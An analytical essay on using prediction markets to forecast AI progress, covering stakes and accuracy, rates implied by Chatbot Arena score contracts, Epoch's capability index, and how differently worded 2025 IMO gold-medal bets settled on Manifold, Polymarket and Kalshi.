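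Hanson saw this problem and imagined a food company that wants to suppress evidence that peanut butter is deadly. The company could bet heavily to push the price down, but it would have to keep paying for as long as other people were willing to bet against it. Its own employees, knowing it was bluffing, could quietly do so. The argument depends on enough well-informed people with money betting against the company, and a contract on an obscure benchmark may not attract them.

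Betting may change what people think as well as what they admit to thinking. *Participating in a Climate Prediction Market Increases Concern about Global Warming* (Cerf, Matz and MacIver, 2023) reports two field studies in which people bet on climate events. Taking part changed their concern about climate change, their support for action and their knowledge of the subject. The change depended on how well their bets had done in the first study, but not in the second. People who bet on the climate for weeks also spend weeks paying attention to it, so the money itself may not explain the change. Greater concern also isn't the same as better forecasting. The knowledge result is more relevant here because it suggests that a stake can get people to learn about a subject they might otherwise have ignored.

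### Real money and play money

If stakes mattered a great deal, real-money markets should be more accurate than play-money markets. *Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared real-money prices on TradeSports with play-money prices on NewsFutures for 208 American professional football games in the 2003–04 season. The play-money prices were just as accurate.

They suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Real money gives people more reason to look for information. Play money may combine information better, because everyone on the site starts with the same balance and the richest traders are those who have been right before, whereas traders on a real-money exchange may have been rich before they joined.

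Rosenbloom and Notz (2006), in *Statistical Tests of Real-Money versus Play-Money Prediction Markets*, found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate outside sport. This is compatible with the different result for sport. Football fans study injuries and form for pleasure, so they will use that research on a play-money site without being paid. Fewer people study questions about business or politics for pleasure, so money might make more of a difference there.

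AI falls somewhere between subjects people follow for fun and those they need to be paid to think about. Many people follow new models as keenly as others follow football, and will argue about a leaderboard for free. But reading a benchmark's rules, checking which results count and estimating when the next model will appear are duller tasks, and more like the kind people need to be paid to do.

Neither comparison assigned people at random to real or play money. Each exchange had its own users, who had chosen to join it, so a difference in accuracy could come from any of the four effects. Two large effects could also cancel each other out and leave the exchanges equally accurate.

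Newer platforms should allow better comparisons, but they rarely ask the same question, and accuracy scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are. A site that mostly asks whether large companies will go bankrupt this week will score very well whoever bets there. Asterisk's analysis covered 5,703 settled contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket judged potentially useful, but found too few questions in common with Manifold and Metaculus to compare the real-money exchanges with either of them. It concluded that even if the big exchanges are more accurate than earlier methods, they haven't demonstrated it.

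He also gives an example of forecasting with no personal stake. In January 2024 his company entered AI programs in a play-money market, and by his account they outperformed most of the human traders without any fear of losing money. The programs ran on GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, which were already old models when he wrote in 2026.

### Markets against scored forecasts

Stakes also determine how much each opinion counts. A forecasting platform that doesn't use money can instead give more weight to people with good track records.

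*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues, 2017) compared market trading with directly stated probabilities in a geopolitical forecasting tournament. More than 2,400 people forecast 261 events over two seasons. Some, chosen at random, traded in a market and were ranked by their profits. Others stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on their Brier scores. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 30% forecast scores 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it doesn't.

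Market prices were more accurate than the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the researchers improved on that average by giving less weight to old forecasts, giving more weight to people with better records, and adjusting the combined figure to correct its calibration. An average often needs to move towards 0% or 100%, because each person has only part of the evidence and hedges accordingly. After these adjustments, the teams' forecasts were more accurate than the market prices.

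The market weights forecasts in roughly the same ways as the researchers' formulas. New trades replace old prices, successful traders have more to stake, and confident people bet more. The market's advantage over the plain average may have come from this weighting, and the formulas did it better. The tournament is weak evidence about the effect of real stakes, because the traders were competing for rank and not risking their savings.

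A follow-up study, *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), compared small groups of top forecasters with larger groups of less accomplished ones. The small groups were more accurate, but there was no statistically detectable difference between trading and stating probabilities, so choosing the right people mattered more than the method. The study also found that a market using Hanson's automated market maker was more accurate than one using an order book, especially on questions with little trading. AI contracts often have little trading, so this result may be more useful to their designers than the long debate about markets and polls.

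### The dispute over careless traders

Money attracts gamblers as well as experts, and the stakes hardly make a person chasing losses think more carefully. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten, which has long advocated prediction markets, criticized their boom as "mostly degenerate gambling". One of its examples was a market with $686,000 staked on how many times Elon Musk would tweet that week. In 1990 Hanson cited a figure that about 2% of people can't resist risking more than they can afford.

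The usual reply is that careless bettors give informed traders a financial reason to work carefully. If gamblers push a contract to 40 cents when the true chance is 30%, an informed trader can buy "no" at 60 cents and expect to collect 70. Her expected profit grows as the gamblers bet more carelessly. Hanson hoped that popular play would end up "subsidizing professional efforts", and he pointed to Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who bet on the weather against the bookmaker William Hill. By Hanson's account, Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month over six months, against odds that came from the official weather service. The weather service took no notice of him, but William Hill was losing money and changed its odds.

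That is one colourful case, from an author making an argument. More general evidence partly supports the reply. Bartlett found that Kalshi's market makers profit from over-optimistic bettors, so careless bets do give someone a financial reason to stay in the market. But long shots on Kalshi are overpriced, so the correction is incomplete, at least for cheap contracts.

Gamblers' losses also subsidize knowledge only of the subjects they bet on, so someone who bets badly on football pays people who know about football. The median contract in Asterisk's useful group attracts about $42,000 in trades. An informed trader who took the other side of $10,000 of that, with an average advantage of 10 cents on the dollar, could expect to make $1,000. This might pay for a day or two of reading, but not for anything like the $300,000 experiment in Hanson's story.

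Asterisk's figures don't suggest that the boom has made the useful contracts much more accurate. Their accuracy improved until early 2025 but has not improved since, although the exchanges as a whole grew enormously. In contracts shorter than 90 days, volume and accuracy are not linked, perhaps for a similar reason. Asterisk suggests that the busiest contracts may concern entertaining subjects that attract less informed traders, that experts take time to arrive, and that a large volume may come from a few people betting thousands of dollars each rather than from many traders.

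Astral Codex Ten is more trusting of market prices. Several thousand people had put $6 million into a contract on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of January, and it thought the 20% price was probably the most accurate figure available, even with gamblers in the market. It offered no test of this. Even if it is right, a small contract on a technical benchmark has neither that much money in it nor worldwide news coverage to inform bettors.

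Hanson thought gambling would be less of a problem for science, because the questions take so long to settle that they offer little excitement. This is plausible for a contract on what AI systems will do in 2030. But Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts, which Asterisk singles out for criticism, settle fast enough to appeal to the people Hanson was worried about.

### Slow, technical questions

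Money should affect forecasting least where people get little feedback. Camerer and Hogarth found it hard to imagine that incentives would do much for people who never learn how good their earlier decisions were. Football bettors get feedback every weekend, but someone forecasting when AI will be able to do most paid work could wait decades for it, and even a benchmark contract may take a year to settle.

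Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the shortage of settled forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check who is well calibrated. Their review for the research organisation RAND, which language models drafted under human direction, also notes that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions about timelines from the same data. Forecasting timelines therefore resembles the harder problems in Nairobi more than the short puzzles. If forecasters disagree about whether a trend will continue, paying them more to study it probably won't resolve the disagreement.

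A good record in one kind of market may not help much in another, either. Camerer and Hogarth describe an experiment by Kagel and Levin on auctions in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimates the item's value. With three bidders, people gradually learned to bid less. When the number rose to six, they bid more, although they should have bid even less, because the most optimistic of six guesses is likely to be further from the truth than the most optimistic of three. Similarly, a trader who has learned to price elections, or even last year's benchmarks, may misprice a new kind of question.

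AI forecasting contests often offer prizes. If only the top few entrants win anything, an extreme forecast can have a better chance of winning than an honest one. Economists avoid such schemes for this reason, although Camerer and Hogarth noted in 1999 that nobody had tested the effect very carefully.

The honesty effect is more likely to carry over, provided the question is specific and the stake is large enough to matter to the person making the claim. The selection effect is also more likely to carry over, since the tournament evidence suggests that finding good forecasters matters more than choosing between a market and a poll. Sarma and colleagues treat investment in AI as a forecast by people with "skin in the game". Investors have reason to do their research, and they stake far more than anyone bets on Kalshi. But a company can be a good investment because its current products sell,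 so the amount invested doesn't imply a date for any particular milestone.

Atanasov and his colleagues found that team forecasts had their greatest advantage over the market at the beginning of long-running questions, when there is little news to trade on and traders face a long wait to collect. This is the tournament result that applies most directly to AI, because a contract on a benchmark score two years away starts out under the same conditions. A practised team may therefore give a better early estimate than the market price, even if its members have staked no money.

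## From many probabilities to a rate of progress

A single probability, whether from a team or a market, can't show how fast progress is expected to be. Suppose traders see a 32% chance that some AI model will pass a certain score by December. They may expect steady progress that will probably fall just short, or they may expect about a one-in-three chance of a leap far past that score and hardly any progress otherwise. The prices of bets on higher scores would distinguish these views. They would fall quickly towards zero if traders expected steady progress, and stay near 32% if traders expected a leap or almost nothing.

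### Several thresholds for one date

Polymarket has a set of contracts like this on the best score any model reaches on Chatbot Arena by 31 December 2026. Chatbot Arena, now just Arena, is the ranking behind Kalshi's contract on the best AI. It uses the Bradley-Terry method to turn visitors' votes into scores that work much like chess ratings. If one model leads another by d points, it should win a share of their contests equal to

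1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 44 points means winning about 56% of the time, and a lead of 194 points about 75%.

By mid-May 2026, Polymarket's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* (2026) had already paid out on the contract for 1500. The price was 32% for 1550, 18% for 1600, 11% for 1650 and 10% for 1700. Any model that reaches 1600 has also reached 1550, so the difference between neighbouring prices gives the chance that the year's best score falls between the corresponding scores.

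| Best score by 31 December | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1550 | 100 − 32 | 68% |
| 1550 to 1599 | 32 − 18 | 14% |
| 1600 to 1649 | 18 − 11 | 7% |
| 1650 to 1699 | 11 − 10 | 1% |
| 1700 or more | 10 | 10% |

The median is the score that the year's best has an even chance of beating. It must be below 1550, since 68% of the probability is below that score. The top score at the time was 1506, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-high, according to que.es' *GPT-5.5 reina en el ranking modelos IA 2026* (2026). So the median forecast gain was less than 44 points over seven and a half months, or under 5.9 points a month.

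The prices also put a floor under the average gain. Multiply the width of each step by the chance of completing it, and add the results:

44 × 0.32 + 50 × 0.18 + 50 × 0.11 + 50 × 0.10 = 33.6 points

The sum of 33.6 points works out to at least 4.5 points a month. The true average would be higher, because the sum leaves out partly completed steps and anything above 1700. But 19.4 of the 33.6 points come from the 10% chance of reaching 1700, so the average depends mostly on the contract with the least trading, about $5,000 in all.

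That contract also produces the oddest figure in the table, a 1% chance of a score between 1650 and 1700 beside a 10% chance of one above 1700. Taken literally, these figures mean that a model that reached 1550 would have a 56% chance of reaching 1600, but one that reached 1650 would have a 91% chance of reaching 1700. It is hard to see why progress would get so much easier at higher scores. A change in Arena's method could lift every score at once. Arena started counting a new group of votes on 12 May, but it told users in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) to expect only slight shifts.

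More likely, nobody was correcting the prices. Orrery, a site that tracks Polymarket, recorded no trades over 24 hours in either the 1650 contract (*Will any AI model reach a Chatbot Arena score of at least 1650*) or the 1700 contract. Sceptics would have had to tie up 90 cents until the end of the year to win 10 cents.

Another Polymarket question about the same score, *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?*, had "None in 2026" at 56% in mid-May, which implies a 44% chance of reaching 1550 instead of 32%. A trader who bought "None" for 56 cents and the 1550 contract for 32 cents would have collected $1 for her 88 cents whether or not a model reached 1550. In practice she would have paid more, because Orrery's *Will no company have an AI model hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* lists a spread of 8 cents on "None" alone. The two implied probabilities were still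 10 points apart in early June.

Polymarket later added thresholds closer to the current score, which should have helped to locate the median. On 24 July, however, Orrery's 1510 contract was priced at 43 cents and its 1520 contract at 64 cents. These prices can't both be probabilities, because any score that reaches 1520 has also reached 1510. Total trading in the 1520 contract was $132.

### Where the score is now

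Arena publishes two versions of its scores. One adjusts for style, so that a model can't rise in the ranking just by writing long, heavily formatted answers. LMSYS (2024), the research group that started the ranking, adjusts for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items. The Polymarket contracts use the unadjusted scores.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the default ranking on 22 November 2026 with a score of 1527 (Arena, 2026). DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) gives the same model 1539 on 24 November, apparently without the adjustment. If that score is unadjusted, the model was 11 points short of 1550 on the score that matters for the contracts, with five weeks left.

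That would be a gain of 33 points since mid-May, or about 5.2 a month. If the 68% chance of a score below 1550 is spread evenly between 1506 and 1550, the May prices imply a median of 1538, almost exactly the score in late November. But nothing in the prices justifies an even spread, and one close match is weak evidence that the traders forecast well.

The starting score is uncertain too. GPT-5.5-high scored 1506 in May but was missing from Arena's top 15 in November, when the lowest score on that list was 1493. Either its score had dropped by at least 13 points or the two scores come from different versions of the ranking. A ten-point error in the starting score changes the monthly rate by more than a point.

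A monthly rate also hides how uneven the gain was. The top score in Arena's default ranking was still 1506 in September. Gemini 4 Argon joined on 30 September, and the top score for 5 to 11 October was 1525, according to *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from the Chinese technology site IT之家. One release therefore accounted for nearly all the progress since May, and a rate measured from May to September would have been zero.

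Argon's score then slipped to 1520 as its votes rose from about 4,900 to 28,900. New models' scores are noisy, and IT之家 reports a margin of error of 10 points either way for Carbon's late-November score. Since a contract pays as soon as any model reaches the threshold, an early score that is high by chance may be enough to trigger payment. The contracts therefore measure the highest observed score, which will tend to be a little above the best model's true score.

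### One threshold, several dates

The same subtraction works when the score stays fixed and the deadline changes. Suppose invented market prices give a model a 20% chance of reaching 1550 by the end of December 2026, 35% by the end of March 2027, 55% by the end of June and 80% by the end of December 2027. The chance that it first reaches 1550 is then 15% between January and March, 20% between April and June, and 25% in the second half of the year, with 20% left for later or never. The median arrival date is between April and June, or about 7 June if the 20% for those months is spread evenly.

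Prices for successive dates also show whether traders expect the milestone to become more likely as time passes. If no model has reached 1550 by the end of December, the chance that one does in the next three months is 15/80, or 19%. If none has by the end of March, the chance for the following three months is 20/65, or 31%.

When arrival times are uncertain, the average speed is higher than the speed calculated from the average time. Suppose a 50-point gain is equally likely to take 5 months or 20. The possible speeds are 10 and 2.5 points a month, which average 6.25. But the average time is 12.5 months, and 50 points in 12.5 months is 4 points a month. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. Medians avoid the problem because the median time and the median speed describe the same case.

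The most useful arrangement is a grid with several scores and several dates. Each date has its own median score, and the speed is the difference between two medians divided by the number of months between their dates. If the medians were 1541 for December 2026, 1565 for June 2027 and 1601 for December 2027, traders would expect 4 points a month in the first half of 2027 and 6 in the second. Uncertainty about the starting score doesn't affect the result, because the calculation doesn't use today's score. This method needs at least two dates to give a speed and at least three to show whether traders expect it to change.

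### When a price moves the same way again and again

If traders expected a 30-cent contract to cost 40 cents next month, they would buy it today until the difference disappeared. So today's price should equal the average of the prices it might have later, apart from a small return for tying up money. If the prices of contracts on AI milestones rise on average, month after month, traders have been underestimating progress.

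A fair price can be more likely to move in one direction than the other. Suppose there is a 25% chance that a laboratory releases a strong model this month, which would raise the price to 60 cents. Otherwise the price will fall to 20 cents. The average is 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 20, or 30 cents, so 30 cents is a fair price today even though the price will probably fall. Contracts with a deadline often behave this way, losing a little value each week that nothing happens and jumping when something does.

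The 1550 contract lost value over the summer of 2026. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, on a trading site, had it at 26.5% in early June, and Orrery had it at 20% on 24 July. We can estimate how much of this drop came from time running out by assuming that a model was equally likely to reach 1550 on any day after mid-May, when 230 days were left. If none had done so with d days left, the fair price would be 1 − 0.68^(d/230).

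| Date | Price for 1550 | Price if only time had passed |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | 32% | 32% |
| Early June | 26.5% | 30% |
| 24 July | 20% | 24% |

Time alone explains about 8 of the 12 points, and the remaining 4 could easily be noise in a market this thin. The probability fell more steeply on the question about which company gets there first. The implied chance of reaching 1550 was 57% on 19 March, according to PredictMarketCap's *Which company's AI will first hit 1550 on Chatbot Arena in 2026?* (2026), and 36.5% in early June, according to Accrue's page on the same question. Time alone would have lowered it to about 46%. This is better evidence that traders had been too optimistic in March, but it still comes from a single question about a single score.

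Telling bias from bad luck takes many more. Counting rises and falls won't do, since a fair price can fall most of the time, so the test needs the average size of the error. Take contracts that all start at 30% and subtract the starting price from the outcome (1 or 0) of each. With fair prices the average should be close to zero, but the individual results vary so much that a small bias is hard to see. To have an 80% chance of detecting a bias, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, one would need roughly this many independent questions:

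| True chance when the price is 30% | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 35% | 680 |
| 40% | 170 |
| 50% | 44 |

Checking the prices every day instead of only at the start and the end doesn't reduce these numbers much, because the daily changes add up to the same total.

The need for independent questions makes the task even harder. Four contracts on the same Arena score are nearly one question, because the same number settles all of them. Contracts on different benchmarks overlap too, since one strong release can raise many scores in the same week. If n questions have an average correlation of r with each other, they provide about as much evidence as n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent ones. With a modest correlation of 0.1, 170 questions provide about as much evidence as 9.5 independent ones, and adding more questions would never bring the total above 10. Covering more years, with different releases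 in them, does help. The same reasoning applies to forecast dates, such as Metaculus's date for general AI, where repeated revisions of one question add even less independent evidence.

### Why bets on the leader don't measure speed

Traders bet much more on which company is ahead than on scores. All the score contracts together had attracted $89,672 by mid-May, while Polymarket's question about the leading company at the end of January 2026 drew $29 million, over 300 times as much, according to DeFi Rate. DeFi Rate reports about $110 million in trading on such questions on Polymarket from August 2025 to February 2026, but Asterisk counts only $25 million up to early March. The two figures presumably cover different markets or measure volume differently.

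These questions concern only rank, so the bets give very little information about the speed of progress. Anthropic won every monthly contract on Polymarket from February to September 2026. The top score hardly moved from May to September, but the contracts would have settled the same way if all the leading models had gained 100 points. Google won in October after its 20-point jump, and it would also have won with a jump of five points.

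Frequent changes of leader are not a good measure of progress either. According to que.es, the top three models were within a point of each other in mid-May, so the lead could have changed every week without any real progress.

Some bettors study the pace of releases. Hindustan Times' *Gamblers Now Bet on AI Models Like Racehorses* (2025) describes a Harvard student who searches Google's apps and public code for signs of an unreleased Gemini model. Knowing when a model will appear would also help with contracts on scores, but hardly anyone trades those, so he uses what he finds to bet on rank.

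### Indices made from test results

There are better measures of past progress than any betting market. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Averaging the scores would not work, because laboratories test their models on different benchmarks and old ones become too easy. Epoch instead estimates a capability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark, choosing values that fit all the known scores as well as possible. The expected score is roughly

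1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score about 50%. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 on this index in August 2025, and its later model GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in Epoch's September 2026 assessment. Epoch estimated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. This estimates the speed of progress directly, without inferring it from bets.

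Scores on Epoch AI's index are uncertain. The small model GPT-5.4 mini scores 149.0, with a range from 145.8 to 155.0. That range is 9.2 points wide, or nearly eight months of progress at the recent rate. The outcome of a bet also depends on which measure it uses, because Epoch's index is based on correct answers to test questions and Arena's text ranking is based on which answers people prefer. GPT-6 Astra set the record on Epoch's index, but no OpenAI model was among the top 15 in Arena's ranking in November, although Astra had joined it on 11 September.

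Epoch's index doesn't forecast progress. Extending the trend from Astra's 167 gives about 186 by the end of 2027, but this assumes that the next sixteen months will be like the last two years. Traders could account for a chip shortage, a delayed release or a new training method before it affected any test score. If contracts on the index had a median of 192 for the same date, traders would be expecting about 19 points a year instead of the trend's 14. The market would thus add an estimate of how much the pace will change, and the spread of its prices would indicate how unsure traders were.

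### What a usable betting index would need

The Arena contracts had one deadline, thresholds too far above the current score, and very little trading. A better index would start with perhaps ten measures that don't all depend on the same skills, such as mathematics, programming, long office tasks and scientific research. For each measure, the thresholds should be close enough together that no gap contains more than about a fifth of the probability; in the Arena contracts, the gap below 1550 contained 68%.

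The contracts would also have to name the version of each measure. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reports that the best score on one popular index fell from 73 to 50 in January 2026 because the firm that runs it switched to harder tests. A contract that didn't name the version would have counted this as a sharp decline in AI capability.

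Each measure needs at least three deadlines, though four deadlines spaced six months apart would be better. As each deadline passes, the exchange would add a new one after the last. The index could then always report the expected speed over the coming year by interpolating between the two nearest deadlines. With a single fixed deadline, the figure would cover twelve months in January but only three in October, so readers couldn't compare them.

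Liquidity is the hardest part, since traders have shown so little interest in these questions. A sponsor could pay for Hanson's automated market maker, which sets all the prices for one date together and so can't make a score above 1520 more likely than a score above 1510. With ten score ranges per date and the liquidity parameter b set at $5,000, moving a range from 50% to 60% would cost a trader about $1,100. That would discourage careless bets, but someone with good information could still afford it. The sponsor could lose at most b × ln(10), or about $11,500, on each date. Ten measures with four dates each would make 40 such markets, with a maximum total loss of about $460,000.

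## How a claim about AI is worded and settled

The prices in such an index can only forecast the claims as written, however well a sponsor funds it. A trader can be right about what AI will do and still lose because the contract covered something slightly different. The 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the best example so far, because traders could bet on it in at least half a dozen ways and the bets did not all resolve the same way.

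The Olympiad is an annual contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and write out full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points. The score needed for a gold medal changes from year to year. It was 29 out of 42 in 2024 and 35 in 2025.

### Two forecasts from 2022

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky study the dangers of advanced AI and disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. In February 2022, after an argument the previous autumn, Christiano published their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiad. He gave an 8% chance that, in at least one year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and he specified in advance that this would usually mean problem 6. *Will an AI get gold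 on any International Math Olympiad*, a market on the play-money site Manifold, reproduces both men's words.

Christiano and Yudkowsky staked reputation instead of money on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano gave it an 8% chance and Yudkowsky 16%. Christiano wrote that if Yudkowsky won, he would get one bit of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI won gold, that person should trust Christiano only 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky, because Christiano had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%.

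If Yudkowsky and Christiano were Kelly bettors with $100 each, the price would be 12 cents, the average of their beliefs. Yudkowsky would have $133.33 and Christiano $66.67 after a yes, or $95.45 and $104.55 after a no. Christiano added that neither of them had thought very hard about the question, so readers could reasonably change their opinion by less than these amounts suggest.

The two forecasts had different deadlines. Yudkowsky meant that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025, while Christiano meant an AI that existed before the contest in July. Between those dates, the problems and their solutions would become widely available online. Christiano later wrote that he would have said 10% if an AI could attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and a much higher figure if it could attempt any past Olympiad at any time.

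Manifold's market had the same confusion. It would settle as yes if either man acknowledged that an AI had succeeded, and in July 2024 its title changed from "by 2025" to "by the end of 2025". Early in 2025 two traders argued about whether a new OpenAI model could win the bet by solving the 2024 problems, which might not have been in its training data. One thought this would settle the bet at least in spirit. The other bet 10,000 mana, Manifold's play money, on no. Christiano then ruled in Manifold's comments that only the 2025 contest counted.

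Other traders were still uneasy. One wrote on Manifold that he kept returning to the market and deciding not to bet, because the result would depend on whether two people thought the test was fair. He also thought the rules favoured yes, since one man's word could settle the market that way but nobody's word could settle it as no. In the spring of 2025, a trader pointed out that Manifold priced this market differently from others on the same contest, and asked for clearer rules. Another trader had asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on the question, especially in edge cases. Yudkowsky answered that he expected to work out with his opponent how their debate had settled, and hoped they would write it up in enough detail for the market to use.

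### From 85% to under 50%, and then gold

Manifold's price for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) was around 85% in early 2025. On 12 July, three days before the cut-off for building the AI, it was 45%. A commenter later recalled the odds falling from about 50% to about 26% over the following week. Another, in the discussion under *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), put the price at about 40% just before the news. These are recollections and may refer to different markets or days, but in both accounts the price was below 50% after the exam had ended.

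OpenAI announced on 19 July (Willison 2025) that an experimental language model had scored 35 points, exactly enough for gold. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher as saying that the result surprised many of his own colleagues. According to one commenter, the price on Manifold jumped to 93%.

The commenter who remembered 26% said the price fell because traders had given a lot of weight to the possibility that no laboratory would bother. This looked more likely with each day that passed without news. A contract on a milestone pays only if someone builds a capable system, tests it under the right conditions and publishes the result. Suppose traders thought there was a 60% chance that some laboratory's model could win gold and, if one could, a 45% chance that its laboratory would enter it and announce the score in time. A contract paying $1 would then trade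 at 0.6 × 0.45, or 27 cents. Someone who read that price as the chance that the capability existed would get less than half of the traders' 60% estimate.

OpenAI had three former medallists grade its proofs, and they had to agree on each score. Two days later, Google announced that its model had also scored 35, graded by the Olympiad's own coordinators. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collects the reactions in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025). In one, the mathematician Terence Tao listed changes to the exam that could turn a team that might not even win bronze into one that reliably wins gold. He declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been disclosed beforehand.

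Christiano had already addressed most of Tao's list in the detailed criteria he posted on Manifold before the contest. Several of his rules closely match Tao's concerns.

| Change to the exam | Christiano's rule for the bet |
|---|---|
| Contestants get days instead of hours | The system must finish each day's problems within 4.5 hours. If the company won't say how long it took and the method seems to need a huge amount of computing, assume it took longer. |
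| Someone rewrites the questions first | A translation into formal mathematical language is fine if it would give a human contestant no meaningful help. |
| Many contestants try, and the leader submits the best answer | The system may divide its own computing power among many attempts and choose between them automatically. The company may not run a hundred full attempts and report the one that won. |
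| A team that fails withdraws quietly | No rule against it. A hundred companies may each make an attempt, and one success settles the bet. |

The last row reflects a difference in purpose. Tao wanted to compare systems fairly, so the failures matter to him. Christiano was betting on whether any system could win gold, which doesn't depend on how many others fail. But luck is more likely to affect the result of his bet. If a hundred companies each had an independent 2% chance of winning gold by luck, the chance that at least one would succeed is 87%.

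He also said he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, so OpenAI's score could count alongside Google's. A claim of gold was therefore enough for Yudkowsky to win his bit. A trader who had bet on yes later reported a small profit and a place among the market's top traders, which suggests that the market settled on yes. However, neither model solved problem 6, so the result favoured Christiano's 4% forecast about the hardest problem. Mowshowitz says the overall result was not very clear-cut, because Christiano's doubts had mostly been about that problem.

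The medal was also a noisy measure of ability. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He rated the five problems that both models solved at 5 to 25, and the sixth at 50. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Only one other year since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

Google's specialised AlphaProof system solved a problem rated 40 for difficulty at the 2024 contest. But it and a companion geometry program finished with 28 points, one short of gold, and took up to three days on some problems. A bet on gold would therefore have lost in 2024 and won in 2025, even though the 2025 models solved no problem that hard. Epoch AI does see progress in reliability, because the 2025 models had one submission per problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

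### The same contest, the opposite answer

Polymarket's contract on the same achievement drew about $1 million from 929 traders, according to Struct, a site that lists the exchange's trades. The contract would settle as yes if any AI "gets a gold medal" at the Olympiad by 31 December 2025. Two companies claimed gold and the contest's coordinators confirmed one of the claims, yet in the last trades, around January 2026, yes sold for a tenth of a cent.

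The reason was in the next sentence of the rules, which named two outside bodies as the source for the answer. One was the IMO Grand Challenge. Yudkowsky had noticed in 2021 that it required the AI's code to be public before the first day of the contest, and had called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle". The other was the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO), a $10 million fund that the trading firm XTX Markets set up in 2023. The Oxford Mathematical Institute announced at the launch that AIMO's $5 million grand prize was for the first publicly shared model to reach gold. OpenAI and Google had kept their models private, so neither company could win the Grand Challenge or the AIMO prize.

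Buyers of yes had an arguable case, because Polymarket's rules said that a win in either competition would settle the contract as yes but did not plainly say that nothing else would. They could have argued that Google's officially graded score counted as a gold medal under the rules' first sentence, though others could have replied that no AI can get a medal because the medals go to students. Yes shares traded at 0.1 cents, so traders clearly expected the buyers' argument to fail.

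Kalshi's version had stricter legal terms than its market page suggested. *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* said the market would pay if an AI "has won the gold medal", and that the Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets would verify the outcome. The legal terms, in Kalshi's *IMOAI*, don't mention a medal. They require the Grand Challenge or the AIMO grand prize to have been won before the specified date. Under those terms, the market would not pay for a private model's gold score, even if the contest's president confirmed it. A chart on the market page ends in April 2025, when a yes contract cost about 30 cents and $88,019 had been traded.

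A trader commented on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* that real-money markets were at 30% while Manifold, which uses play money, was at 70%. Another trader suggested that the real-money markets were probably about an open-source AI. If so, the gap may reflect a difference between the questions rather than greater caution among people betting real money.

If so, the prices didn't contradict each other. Any public model that won gold would have satisfied both kinds of contract, so the 40-point difference was the chance that only a private model would succeed. That is roughly what happened. Still, the two prices imply that if any AI won gold, there was a 43% chance (30/70) that the winners would include a prize-winning public model. This seems high, since traders on Manifold were pointing out that open models were well behind the laboratories' private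 ones, and some of the people who paid 30 cents had probably read the contract's title but not its terms.

Manifold's users wrote other versions. One market allowed any AI but banned internet searches and required the score to be reported within a month of the contest. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that at least some outsiders could already use the model when the problems came out. *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad* required only that the AI "win Gold".

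| Claim | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and Yudkowsky's forecasts (Manifold) | Either man acknowledges gold by an AI built before the contest | Apparently yes |
| Gold at "this Olympiad" (Manifold) | An AI wins gold in 2025 | Yes |
| Gold by a publicly accessible AI (Manifold) | Outsiders could already run the model | No, on 29 July 2025 |
| "AI wins IMO gold" (Polymarket) | One of two outside bodies shows that an AI has won its prize | Yes at 0.1 cents after the deadline |
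| "AI wins IMO gold" (Kalshi) | The same two prizes, with no mention of a medal | No payment for a private model |

The choice of market would change any measure of progress built from it. Forecasters in different markets were predicting different events, so those in one market were not necessarily more accurate than those in another.

A title that names the prize avoids much of this ambiguity. Manifold's *Will the AIMO (Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad) Grand Prize be won* was about whether XTX Markets would announce a winner before 2026, and readers could not easily mistake it for a question about what Google's best private model can do.

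Manifold also ran a cash-prize version of the Christiano and Yudkowsky market alongside the play-money one. It cancelled the cash-prize version on 9 December 2024, according to that version's page on Manifold, while the play-money version continued with the same criteria.

### The 2026 repeat

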